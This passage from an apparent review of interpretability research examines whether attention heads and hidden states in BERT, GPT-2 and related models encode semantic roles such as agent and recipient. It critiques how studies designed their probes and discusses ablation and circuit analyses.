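*Exploring Semantics in Pretrained Language Model Attention* (Charpentier, Cugliari and Guille, 2024) measured how much the mask matters. It tested RoBERTa and GPT-2 on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of concepts and their relations. "The bears invaded Sicily" and "the bears' invasion of Sicily" have the same graph, with the bears as Arg0 and Sicily as Arg1. AMR takes these labels from PropBank and adds others, such as time and location. Because AMR also covers nouns like "invasion", it is less tied to grammatical positions than PropBank labels on verbs alone.

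The researchers started from about 59,000 sentences with AMR graphs and kept pairs of words in which each word matched a single concept. For each pair, they recorded the score from every head before the softmax turns scores into weights. RoBERTa yields 288 scores per pair, because each of its 144 heads has a score in both directions, while GPT-2 yields 144. A linear classifier then used these scores to sort the pairs into 18 categories, including one for unrelated words.

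They also trained a third classifier on all 288 scores from GPT-2, including those the mask removes. GPT-2 computes these scores before it applies the mask, so the researchers could record them without changing how the model runs.

The first row below gives balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the 18 categories. Guessing would score about 6%. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100.

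| Measure | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with masked scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 62% | 44% | 56% |
| Arg0 | 74 | 60 | 69 |
| Arg1 | 63 | 34 | 55 |
| Arg2 | 33 | 20 | 29 |
| Time | 63 | 29 | 54 |
| Location | 45 | 22 | 37 |
| No relation | 59 | 44 | 49 |

Adding the masked scores improved GPT-2's result for every category and closed two thirds of the gap to RoBERTa. GPT-2's weaker result therefore comes more from the restriction on what researchers can measure than from what its hidden states contain.

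The extra scores need careful interpretation because GPT-2 discards them and was never trained to get them right. In "the woman was given the milk by the man", for example, the masked score from "woman" to "man" compares the query of "woman", which contains nothing about the later words, with the key of "man", which can reflect the whole sentence. The 56% therefore shows how much information about relations researchers can extract from GPT-2's queries and keys, while the 44% is closer to what its attention can use.

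Part of the gain may also come simply from word order. With only the 144 scores from the later word to the earlier one, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the verb comes before or after the participant, which in English is a strong clue to whether the participant is Arg0 or Arg1. The full set of 288 scores separates the two directions.

The researchers also examined which RoBERTa heads the classifier relied on. Two heads, in layers 8 and 9, mainly indicated that two words were related at all, and three others, in layers 3, 4 and 6, indicated that they were not. The heads that best distinguished one relation from another were mostly in the middle layers. For instance, layer 6 scores from participant to verb make up about 4% of all the scores, but 13% of those ranked in the top three for distinguishing each pair of relations. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer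 Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that GPT-2's attention also matches grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers.

This differs from BERT's layer 11, but the tasks also differ. The AMR classifier learns from ordinary text, in which agents are often people and usually come before the verb. The study includes no reversed sentences and does not report passives separately, so it can't show how much of the Arg0 score of 74 comes from meaning, word order or grammar.

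### What the heads pass on

Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, examined the heads' outputs instead of their attention weights. They tested seven models from the GPT, GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA families. ELECTRA, a model from 2020, learns to spot replaced words. They trained a separate classifier for each head on each of ten tasks, using the head's output of 64 numbers at the summary token, or at the last token in GPT and GPT-2.

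None of the tasks is about semantic roles. The closest involve detecting whether the subject or the object is plural, or whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with another. Many heads in the GPT models did well at detecting whether the subject is plural, whereas only a few stood out in BERT. If roles follow the same pattern, GPT-2 may have no counterpart to BERT's head 5 in layer 11, and researchers would have to look at groups of heads.

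Head outputs were also a good source of information about a sentence. For each task, the researchers joined the outputs of BERT's 12 best heads into 768 numbers, as many as in a hidden state. The table compares these joined outputs with BERT's best layer.

| Task | Best layer | 12 best heads |
|---|---|---|
| Is the subject plural? | 84.7% | 88.2% |
| Is the object plural? | 75.4% | 83.4% |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 78.1% | 88.3% |
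| Has a noun or verb been replaced? | 59.6% | 65.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours the heads, because they can come from any of the 12 layers while a hidden state comes from a single layer. Still, it shows that information can be easier to read from selected heads than from the hidden state they contribute to.

Jo and Myaeng also averaged each head's scores on syntactic tasks and on semantic tasks, and found that heads that did well on one set did well on the other. They conclude that individual heads handle both kinds of information. However, their semantic tasks include identifying verb tense and whether nouns are plural, which are as much grammar as meaning, so the result does not rule out heads that specialise in semantic roles.

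The location of useful heads also varied between models. In the largest ELECTRA model, the best heads for most tasks were in the lower layers, unlike in the two smaller versions. A head's position in BERT is therefore a poor predictor of where useful heads are in another model, even a closely related one.

In *Decomposing Semantic Decomposition Reveals Origin of Thematic Roles in LLMs*, Li, Lynch and van Schijndel (2025) traced role judgements to words instead of attention heads. They trained RoBERTa-Large and GPT-2 Medium to predict proto-role properties, such as whether a participant instigated the event. Over 96% of the sentences in their data were active, so they added passive versions that kept the roles but changed the grammatical positions. Both models then agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

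The researchers split every hidden state into three parts, which come from chosen words, the other words and fixed numbers in the model. They followed the first part through all the layers to measure how much the chosen words raise or lower the final judgement. In one example, "dogs" lowered GPT-2's estimate that the participant instigated the event, while the modifier "police" raised it.

For agent properties, nouns and verbs contributed about equally in RoBERTa, but GPT-2 relied mainly on the nouns. The causal mask probably doesn't fully explain GPT-2's reliance on nouns. In active sentences, the mask prevents the agent's hidden state from including the verb, but the contributions were similar in passives, where the agent comes after the verb. In GPT-2, verbs mattered more for patient properties than for agent properties.

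This is some of the best evidence that a model with GPT-2's design can handle roles in both active and passive sentences. But Li and colleagues trained the models on role judgements, whereas Denning and colleagues studied models trained only to predict words. Their method also sums the contributions of all the heads, so it cannot identify a head that follows agents.

### Subject heads in GPT-2 and newer models

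GPT-2 has heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. The mask allows this because English subjects usually come before their verbs. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) re-examined four such heads in GPT-2 Small that Ryu and Lewis identified in 2021: head 9 in layer 2, head 6 in layer 3, head 3 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 6. The numbering starts at 0, unlike in some studies. A head qualified if the verb's largest attention weight fell on the subject at least 10% more often than on the word just before the verb, the most common position for subjects.

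In Timkey and Linzen's own sentences, the noun nearest the verb is not the subject. In "The flower by the bed is", for example, the subject is "flower", not "bed". All 48 sentences use "is" or "are" followed by a description, such as "blooming", so they do not contrast an agent with a patient.

Studying the outputs of the same heads can give very different results. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) catalogues heads in GPT-2 Small by the features that an autoencoder finds in their outputs. It links head 2 in layer 3 to the subjects of predicates. For head 6 in layer 3, one of the four subject heads, it instead lists fragments of the names of government bodies and phrases about extremes. Both descriptions of head 6 could be true, since one is about where the head attends and the other about what it outputs, but a label such as "subject head" leaves out much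 of what it does.

A single head may also have several functions. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the calculation behind a head's attention scores into separate directions. One direction in GPT-2 separates people and things from verbs. Another gives more attention to the recipient's name in 54–59% of cases, in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 can complete such sentences by choosing the name that appeared only once, so they are a weak test of roles.

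A head can also matter for grammar without concentrating on the subject. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) looked for the components that let GPT-2 choose between "walks" and "walk". Some of the heads it found spread the verb's attention over all the earlier words and changed little when the subject became plural. Most of these studies search for heads that focus sharply on one participant, so they would miss heads like these.

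Work on newer models has the same difficulty separating roles from grammar. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) lists heads in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that it describes as selective for semantic roles. The categories are verb, object, subject and time, and the example sentences include "Alice saw Bob" and "Carol saw Bob", which do not separate subjects from agents. Four of the five subject heads are in the first layer, where heads receive only individual words and their positions. These heads could favour the first name in "Alice saw Bob", but they have no access to the combination of "was" and "by" that makes Bob the agent in "Alice was seen by Bob".

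## Is the comparison between heads and hidden units fair?

The journal version of *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some attention heads capture semantic roles robustly, while hidden states show limited evidence of them. BERT's layer 11 head seems to respond to agents. But a head computes its weights from hidden states, so the weights can't contain role information that those states lack. The two analyses also examined different words, in different formats, and the head analysis started with more help.

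The gap between heads and hidden units is also smaller in the journal version. The best result for hidden units, in layer 5 of GPT-2, now has a 95% confidence interval of 63.6% to 73.8%, up from 59.4% to 66.7% in the 2025 preprint. The best head still scores 79%. The researchers tested heads only in BERT, so they can't compare heads with units in GPT-2, where the units did best.

### Attention weights come from hidden states

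In "the woman was given the milk by the man", BERT's head 5 in layer 11 should give more of the attention from "given" to "man" than to "woman". The ratio of the two weights is

$$\frac{\text{weight on man}}{\text{weight on woman}}=\exp\left(\frac{q_{\text{given}}\cdot k_{\text{man}}-q_{\text{given}}\cdot k_{\text{woman}}}{8}\right)$$

where q is a query and k is a key. The softmax divides both weights by the same total, so the total cancels out. Whatever makes the head prefer the man must therefore come from the hidden states of "given", "man" and "woman" as they enter layer 11. If two sentences had identical hidden states at that point, the head would treat them identically.

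The head reads those states by multiplying numbers from one word by numbers from another, whereas a linear classifier on a summary token only adds up numbers from a single hidden state. Multiplication can reveal a role that addition misses. Suppose one number in the verb's hidden state is 1 in active sentences and −1 in passive ones, and one number in each noun's hidden state is 1 before the verb and −1 after it.

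| Sentence | Verb's number | Lawyer's number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| The author saved the lawyer | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The lawyer was saved by the author | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The product is 1 whenever the lawyer is the agent and −1 whenever the lawyer is the patient. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the two roles. Each number is 1 once and −1 once in the first two rows, and again in the last two, so any weighted sum has the same total over each pair of rows. It therefore can't be high in both of the first two rows and low in both of the last two.

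BERT's hidden states might therefore hold only voice and position, and the head might compute the agent from them. The contrast between heads and units would then be partly right, because the role would first become easy to read in the head. Or the state of "man" might already mark the man as the agent, and the head might simply copy that information. The published results fit both possibilities.

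The head also benefits from BERT's own training. Its query and key matrices each have 768 × 64 numbers, or 98,304 in total (leaving out a few constants), and BERT learned all of them from large amounts of text. The researchers' classifier for heads starts from the output of these trained matrices, while their classifier for hidden units had to learn from 9,000 sentence pairs how to read a summary token.

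### How the two tests differed

Both analyses used the sentences about giving and tested the classifiers on unseen structures. Most other conditions differed.

| | Hidden units | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2, Persimmon | BERT only |
| Words read | Summary token | The two people, the verb, the thing given |
| Numbers per sentence pair | 768, or 4,096 in the larger models | 20 |
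| How the two sentences are combined | Absolute differences | Joined end to end |
| Best result chosen from | 92 layers in four models | 144 heads |

The choice of words probably affects the comparison most. The researchers picked out the relevant words for the heads in advance. The test of the units instead relied on the model having gathered the roles into [CLS] or the full stop, which little in the training of BERT or GPT-2 would lead it to do.

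The classifier for heads may also have had help matching the people across sentences, which the classifier for units did not have. Denning and colleagues label the two people "subject" and "indirect object" and note that either can be the agent. If those labels followed the grammar of each sentence, "the man gave the woman the milk" and "the woman gave the man the milk" would produce almost the same ten weights, since attention weights don't record which word is which, and the classifier could do little better than guess. Its 79% accuracy suggests that each position in the list always stood for the same person, such as the man, whatever that person's role.

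The difference in input size also favours the heads. With 9,000 training pairs, the heads classifier has 450 pairs per input number, while the units classifier has about 12 in BERT and GPT-2 and about 2 in the larger models. A classifier with many inputs and few examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. This is consistent with the results for layer 5 of GPT-2, where accuracy varied widely with the test structures.

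Picking the best of 144 heads is less of a problem than it sounds, because the best result for units is also the best of 92, and the head's lead is too large to be luck. Combining sentences differently for heads and units is also partly defensible. The researchers joined the attention weights because that worked better, while joining the hidden states gave similar or weaker results. But neither format suits a role that is spread over many hidden units.

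### What absolute differences can hide

The 2025 preprint describes the input for hidden units as the difference between two sentences' hidden states, and the journal version specifies that this is the absolute difference, taken unit by unit. This is a sensible way to test whether two things match. If one unit were 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives, its absolute difference would be 0 for every same-role pair and 2 for every opposite-role pair.

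Taking absolute differences works much less well for a role that is spread across many units. In the earlier example, a linear probe adds up small shifts in 768 units and identifies the agent of a single sentence about 98% of the time. Comparing its predictions for two sentences would correctly show whether their roles match in about 96% of cases. Absolute values remove the direction of each shift, so the shifts can no longer add up this way, and even the best weighted sum of the absolute differences would be right only about 54% of the time.

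Those numbers are invented, and the example probably exaggerates the loss. The real pairs share their nouns and verb, so some of the unrelated variation would cancel out. Still, even where accuracy is below 60%, a suitable probe might easily identify the agent from the hidden states. Denning and colleagues describe their classifier as a search for roles in any subspace, meaning any combination of units. But because they take absolute values first, it is much closer to a search for individual units that differ.

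### A limit of three out of four

Joining two sentences end to end keeps the direction of each shift, but it creates another problem for a linear classifier. Each test uses two new structures, *i* and *j*, each with a version 1, in which the man gives, and a version 2, in which the woman gives. Of the four possible pairs, the roles match in (i₁, j₁) and (i₂, j₂) and are opposite in (i₁, j₂) and (i₂, j₁).

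A linear classifier gives each pair a score and answers "same" if the score is above zero. For joined inputs *a* and *b*, the score is

$$f(a,b)=w\cdot a+u\cdot b+c$$

where w and u are lists of weights and c is a constant. If structure *i* always comes first, adding up the scores gives

$$f(i_1,j_1)+f(i_2,j_2)=w\cdot(i_1+i_2)+u\cdot(j_1+j_2)+2c=f(i_1,j_2)+f(i_2,j_1)$$

The two same-role pairs have the same total score as the two opposite-role pairs. Classifying all four correctly would require the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible. The classifier can get at most three of the four pairs right, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%, however clearly the inputs show who the agent is.

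Denning and colleagues used a support vector machine, which would probably do much worse than 75% here. Training minimises the total penalty for pairs that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right. Because the two totals are always equal, no choice of weights brings the combined penalty for the four pairs below what the classifier would get by ignoring its input, so learning about roles would not reduce the penalty.

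Yet BERT's best head scores 79%. The 2025 preprint also gives results for each of the eight combinations of structures that people rated, and the head scores above 75% on all of them.

| Features that differ | Best head in BERT | Layer 5 of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5%, 79%, 79% | 50%, 63.5%, 98.5% |
| 2 | 77%, 79.5%, 79.5%, 84% | 40%, 61.5%, 62%, 77% |
| 3 | 82% | 32% |

The limit doesn't apply to the GPT-2 column, because absolute differences are not a linear function of the two hidden states. But it should apply to the head. Either the classifier for heads was not linear or the order of the sentences varied in a way that helped the classifier.

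The second explanation would apply if, for example, the software listed all the sentences in which the man gives, then all those in which the woman gives, and paired each sentence with the ones after it. In every opposite-role pair, the man would then give in the first sentence and the woman in the second. A linear classifier could get every pair right by answering "opposite" for that combination and "same" for all others. It would get opposite-role pairs in the reverse order wrong, but the data would contain none. A classifier that used only the first sentence could reach 75% accuracy by answering "same" whenever the woman gives and "opposite" whenever the man gives.

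Even then, the head's result would be meaningful, because the order of the sentences doesn't help a classifier that can't identify the agent, and the other 143 heads averaged about 50% on the structures that people rated in the 2024 version. But the head would need to identify the agent in only about 84% of sentences to reach 79%, compared with 88% under the earlier assumption that the order doesn't help. The direct comparisons of the head's attention weights, such as those from the verb to the agent and from the verb to the recipient, don't involve the classifier, so they are unaffected.

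The order also matters for the hidden units. If it is why the limit didn't apply to the heads, the limit probably didn't apply to the joined units either. The units' poor results would then be better evidence that summary tokens have no role signal that a weighted sum can read. If the classifier for heads was non-linear instead, we can learn very little about the units from the joined test. The researchers' code is public, so anyone can check which explanation is right.

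### Do heads do better than people?

The 2024 conference paper states that the best head is more accurate than humans. On the structures that people saw, the head was right 83% of the time, while Denning and colleagues report that 56.9% of participants rated a same-role pair as more similar than an opposite-role pair. Another 11.7% gave both pairs the same rating, an option the classifier didn't have. If half of them had guessed correctly, human accuracy would be about 63%.

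A second error affected this comparison, in addition to the coding error that limited the ratings to 12 sets of sentences. Each participant rated one pair that differed in two syntactic features and one that differed in three. Someone who considered only syntax would tend to prefer the first pair, regardless of its roles. The second group of participants each rated four better-matched pairs, mixed in with 18 unrelated ones. Their ratings produced the later figure of 70.3% (95% confidence interval 62–78.5%).

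Even the later figure measures something different from the classifier's accuracy. A participant counts as correct for ranking two pairs in the right order, while the classifier has the harder task of labeling each pair on its own. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory (normal distributions with equal variance for both kinds of pair), people who rank two pairs correctly 70.3% of the time would label single pairs correctly only about 65% of the time.

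In other ways the comparison is unfair to people. They rated similarity on a slider, with no practice and no instruction to pay attention to roles, while the classifier trained on thousands of pairs with the correct answers. A low human score may only mean that some participants based their ratings more on other things, such as wording or emphasis. They might have answered almost perfectly if asked who gave the milk.

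The journal version is more careful and advises caution in comparing the two kinds of data. It presents the ratings mainly as a check that the test sentences work as intended, though it still notes that some heads scored above the human figure. By the same loose comparison, layer 5 of GPT-2 now looks about as good as people, since its confidence interval includes the human figure of 70.3%.

In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) made a closer comparison by repeating human experiments with models. These experiments swap a verb's participants and test whether this changes how well the verb fits. The models distinguished plausible from implausible verbs to varying degrees, but not consistently across sentences with the same structure. Lee and colleagues conclude that models probably don't relate verbs to their participants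 as people do.

Denning and colleagues' terminology also complicates the comparison, because they call recipients "patients". In the journal version, they explain that they use the word loosely for themes, goals and recipients, because these resemble one another and fall under Dowty's patient-like cluster. But in "the man gave the woman the milk", the milk also has one of Dowty's patient properties, since the man's action causally affects it. The result for heads therefore concerns agents and recipients, while the first experiment, which compared whole hidden states, mostly concerns agents and patients. Some of the difference between heads and units could come from this difference in roles.

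### The researchers' own explanations

Denning and colleagues suggest five possible explanations for the contrast. The roles may be in tokens other than the summary token, or in a non-linear form that their classifier could not read. Both would make the contrast a product of the measurements. They doubt the non-linear explanation, because earlier studies found many other kinds of meaning in linear form, but the multiplication example shows how easily a role could be an exception.

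The other suggestions are about the models. BERT might use roles briefly to predict a word and then discard them. The researchers think this is unlikely because the hidden states for sentences with the same roles should still end up more alike. Roles might also become prominent only when plausibility supports them, and the test sentences remove that support. Or the hidden states might distinguish the rescuer from the rescued and the puller from the pulled, without any general signal for agents.

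The last idea fits the way attention works. When a head attends from "given" to "man", it adds information about the man to the hidden state of "given", not the label "agent". In another sentence, the same head would add information about a lawyer or a teacher. The hidden state could then record who acted every time, but with different numbers for each person. A classifier that relies on one pattern shared by all agents would fail to detect this.

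The researchers also point out that two thirds of their structures are clefts, such as "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to", and that the classifier for hidden units tended to do worse on these. They also ran an easier test, in which all 12 structures appeared in training and only the words were new. Accuracy rose, but the overall pattern was similar, and they suspect the classifier partly memorised the sentence templates. They don't claim that language models can't represent roles as people do.

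### What a matched test would look like

A fairer test could use single sentences instead of pairs, with the task of identifying which of the two people is the giver. This would avoid both the limit of three out of four and the problem with absolute differences. Both analyses should also use the same words. The head analysis would use the weights that the head assigns between "gave", "man" and "woman", and the hidden-unit analysis would use the hidden states of those three words as they enter layer 11.

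A fair comparison would need two kinds of probe on the hidden states. The first would compute a weighted sum of the hidden units. The second would multiply the verb's hidden state by that of the word for each person, using matrices of the same size as a head's. Researchers would also have to try both probes on an untrained BERT, because a probe with about 98,000 parameters might learn to identify the roles by itself. They should choose the best head and layer on some sets of sentences and report the accuracy on others.

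The multiplying probe should be able to match the head's preference for the agent, since it could copy the head's matrices. The result for the weighted sum would be more informative. If the weighted sum identified the giver in both active and passive sentences, roles would be explicit in the hidden states, and the weak results for units would come from the summary token or the way the researchers combined the sentences. If it failed and the multiplying probe succeeded, the head would be computing the role from grammatical information, and the difference between heads and units would be real.

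Applying the weighted sum to the verb's hidden state after layer 11 would then show whether BERT keeps the result. A similar test in GPT-2 could use the attention from the full stop to each person.

People could answer the same question about the same sentences. Researchers could also train a classifier on brain activity, which would be a closer match to hidden states. Denning and colleagues cite earlier studies that used similar linear classifiers to read semantic roles from brain scans.

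## Do the models use the role information found in them?

There is little direct evidence that BERT or GPT-2 uses semantic roles to predict words. Switching off either of the two BERT heads that best link verbs to their participants did not lower its accuracy on standard language tasks. In GPT-2, the best-known circuit for sentences about giving relies on which name is repeated, not on roles. BERT usually favours the right verb when two participants swap places in test sentences, so some information about who did what reaches its predictions. These tests do not show which components supply that information.

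### Why a clear attention pattern may change little

In head 5 of BERT's layer 11, the verb attends more to the agent than to the recipient. This affects BERT's predictions only if the head copies something substantial from the agent and a later part of the model uses it. At most one layer comes after this head, so if BERT is predicting a masked word other than the verb, only the heads in that last layer can carry what the verb has received to that word.

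How much a head copies depends on more than its weights, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out. The head's output for token i is

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is a token's value vector after the head's output matrix. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.6, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8. Anyone who looked only at the weights would pick the wrong token as the more important one.

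The researchers measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, and in one layer 2 head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The separator token tends to have a short vector when it gets a large weight (a correlation of −0.69), so heads copy little from it. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply.

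For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06, so a large weight on "man" does not usually go with a short vector. Common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, but Denning and colleagues' sentences swap the same two people between roles, so differences between the words should largely cancel out. The agent head therefore probably copies more from the agent, but this does not show whether BERT uses what the head copies.

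### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mainly studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. In their models, a single attention layer then combines the hidden states of all the words to make one prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

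If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Another is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word. The average correlation between weights and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task. In a simpler model, where each hidden state reflected only one word, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.84.

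The difference probably arises because an LSTM's hidden state for "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so attending to that state does not necessarily mean relying on the word itself. The same problem applies to BERT, where attention has mixed information from other words into the hidden state of "man" many times by layer 11.

In a second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. One model attended strongly to "waste" in a negative review. They found that very different weights, favouring words such as "was", gave practically the same prediction. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the reason for that prediction.

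Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without the part of the network that normally computes them. Their search shows that the final step can produce similar predictions from other weights, but not that a trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention that was as different as possible. These models matched the predictions, but their weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's test.

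They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed every word in isolation. The table shows that model's F1 scores on two tasks with hospital notes and two with film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Original model | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

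The original weights were more useful than equal weights on every task, and much more useful than the alternative weights on three of the four. Trained attention therefore picks out informative words, even if other weights can lead to the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

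The agent head fits a plausible explanation of how BERT tracks who gave what to whom. To find out whether BERT actually works that way, researchers have to intervene in the model and see what changes.

### Switching off heads in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues switched off each of the two heads that they had found linking FrameNet verbs and other frame words to participants, by making the head's attention weights equal for all tokens. They did this in versions of BERT fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging whether two sentences mean the same and whether one follows from the other. Switching off either head did not lower accuracy on any task. Switching off certain other heads raised it by up to 1.2 percentage points.

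The researchers conclude that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information, but the tasks they tested seldom require it. On two of them, the heads that mattered most attended to words that appeared in both sentences, so BERT could do well by matching words alone. Word meanings also usually reveal the roles in ordinary text. A head that BERT needs to interpret "the author was saved by the lawyer" could therefore make no difference to such tests. Setting a head's attention weights equal also doesn't fully disable it, because it still copies an average of all the words, including the agent.

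Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then set the outputs of attention heads to zero. Removing a single head usually made little difference. They could also reduce any one layer to its best head without a statistically significant loss of performance.

When heads were removed from all the layers at once, the model could lose about 40% of its heads (58 of 144) before its accuracy fell sharply. Many heads that look unnecessary when removed one at a time must therefore do work that other heads can also do. For example, if two heads both copy the agent to the verb and BERT needs only one of them, removing either would have no effect, but removing both would lose the agent. Kovaleva and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since they removed their two heads separately.

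### A GPT-2 circuit that follows a repeated name

The most detailed study of how GPT-2 handles a sentence about giving is Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked for the circuit that lets GPT-2 Small continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's. Its average probability for the recipient is 49%. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on this task, probably because it uses a stricter measure of success.)

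To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one connection at a time. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names. If "Mary" then lost much of its lead over "John", that connection mattered. They worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads in seven groups.

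| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Copy information about "John" |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | The second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
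| Name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Varies | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are off |

At the second "John", the circuit's duplicate token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads copy this information to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John". The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy that name to the output.

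The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Altering the position signal from the earlier heads reduced the lead of "Mary" nearly as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

This process does not require GPT-2 to know who gives and who receives. Choosing the name that is not repeated would also correctly complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was given a drink by" with "John", although the missing person here is the agent. Wang and colleagues did not test such passives, but the example shows why success on their sentences is not evidence that GPT-2 uses semantic roles.

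The researchers did test texts in which both names occur twice, by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the giving. The roles are as clear as before, but GPT-2 preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the increase. When both names occurred twice, GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" about three quarters of the time, which the repeated-name rule cannot explain. GPT-2 might be using the roles there, or the order of the names might be enough. The researchers write that they do not fully understand these cases.

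The study also shows that ablation can be misleading. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, "Mary" lost only 5% of its lead because backup heads took over. Those heads had not stood out while the name movers were working. The researchers suspect that this backup system comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. If BERT has a similar backup for roles, switching off its agent head might have no effect even if the model normally uses that head.

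Wang and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with the same structure and three unrelated names. They did not set the output to zero because later components may depend on the usual level of activity, and zeroing gave erratic results. When they replaced the output of every other head in this way, the 26 heads in the circuit kept 87% of the lead. But the circuit is incomplete. Removing some sets of heads affected it very differently from the whole model, and the researchers left the feed-forward blocks running throughout.

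### Role circuits in Pythia and Llama

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for circuits for semantic roles themselves. They used pairs of prompts such as these:

- "The courier delivered the package to the", which should continue with a goal, such as "office"
- "The courier delivered the package with the", which should continue with an instrument, such as "truck".

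The two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in the preposition. The researchers kept a pair only if the model predicted the intended word for both prompts. The pairs covered eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. The researchers tested three sizes of Pythia and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

Testing every connection by patching would take too long, so they estimated the effects with a method called edge attribution. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

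$$S_{u\to v}=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\bar g_v$$

Here z is the output of u on the first prompt and z′ is its output on the second. The gradient ḡ measures how changes in the input of v affect the model's error on the first prompt, averaged over five points between the two prompts. If z′ − z were (2, −1) and ḡ were (0.5, 0.25), the score would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which means that swapping in the second prompt's activity would raise the error by an estimated 0.75.

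For each role, the researchers kept the 200 connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, and added up the scores at each component. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the top 20 components held about 90–92% of the total for the four roles that the study reports in detail. (In the abstract, Aljaafari and colleagues give 89–92% for up to 28 components.)

The 90% figure makes the circuits look more concentrated than they are, because the total covers only the 200 connections that the researchers had already selected. Those connections link 31 to 36 components. If all of these were equally important, any 20 would hold 56–65% of the total. The circuits are therefore somewhat concentrated, but the figure doesn't show how much of the model's role processing takes place inside them.

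Different roles shared few of their most important components. The researchers take this as evidence that each role has a separate circuit. But each pair also contrasts different prepositions and different kinds of answer. "With the" often precedes a tool and "about the" often precedes an abstract topic, so the circuits could just link prepositions to suitable nouns. In one of the study's examples, "The driver sent the wall about the" should continue with "plan", which a model can get right without making sense of the event.

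The timing also suggests simple associations. Removing the instrument circuit consistently harmed performance from step 32 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps onwards. That is about 0.02% of the way through training, which seems very early for a model to have learned how verbs assign roles. Removing the circuit for beneficiaries, the role closest to a recipient, never became consistently harmful.

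Aljaafari and colleagues reworded the prompts for locations and instruments without changing the role, and the circuits worked about as well. Each circuit therefore probably does not depend on one exact phrase, but the model could still have learned several prepositions that typically precede places. A better test would keep the preposition and change the role. For example, they mention that "with the truck" names an instrument while "with Mary" names a companion.

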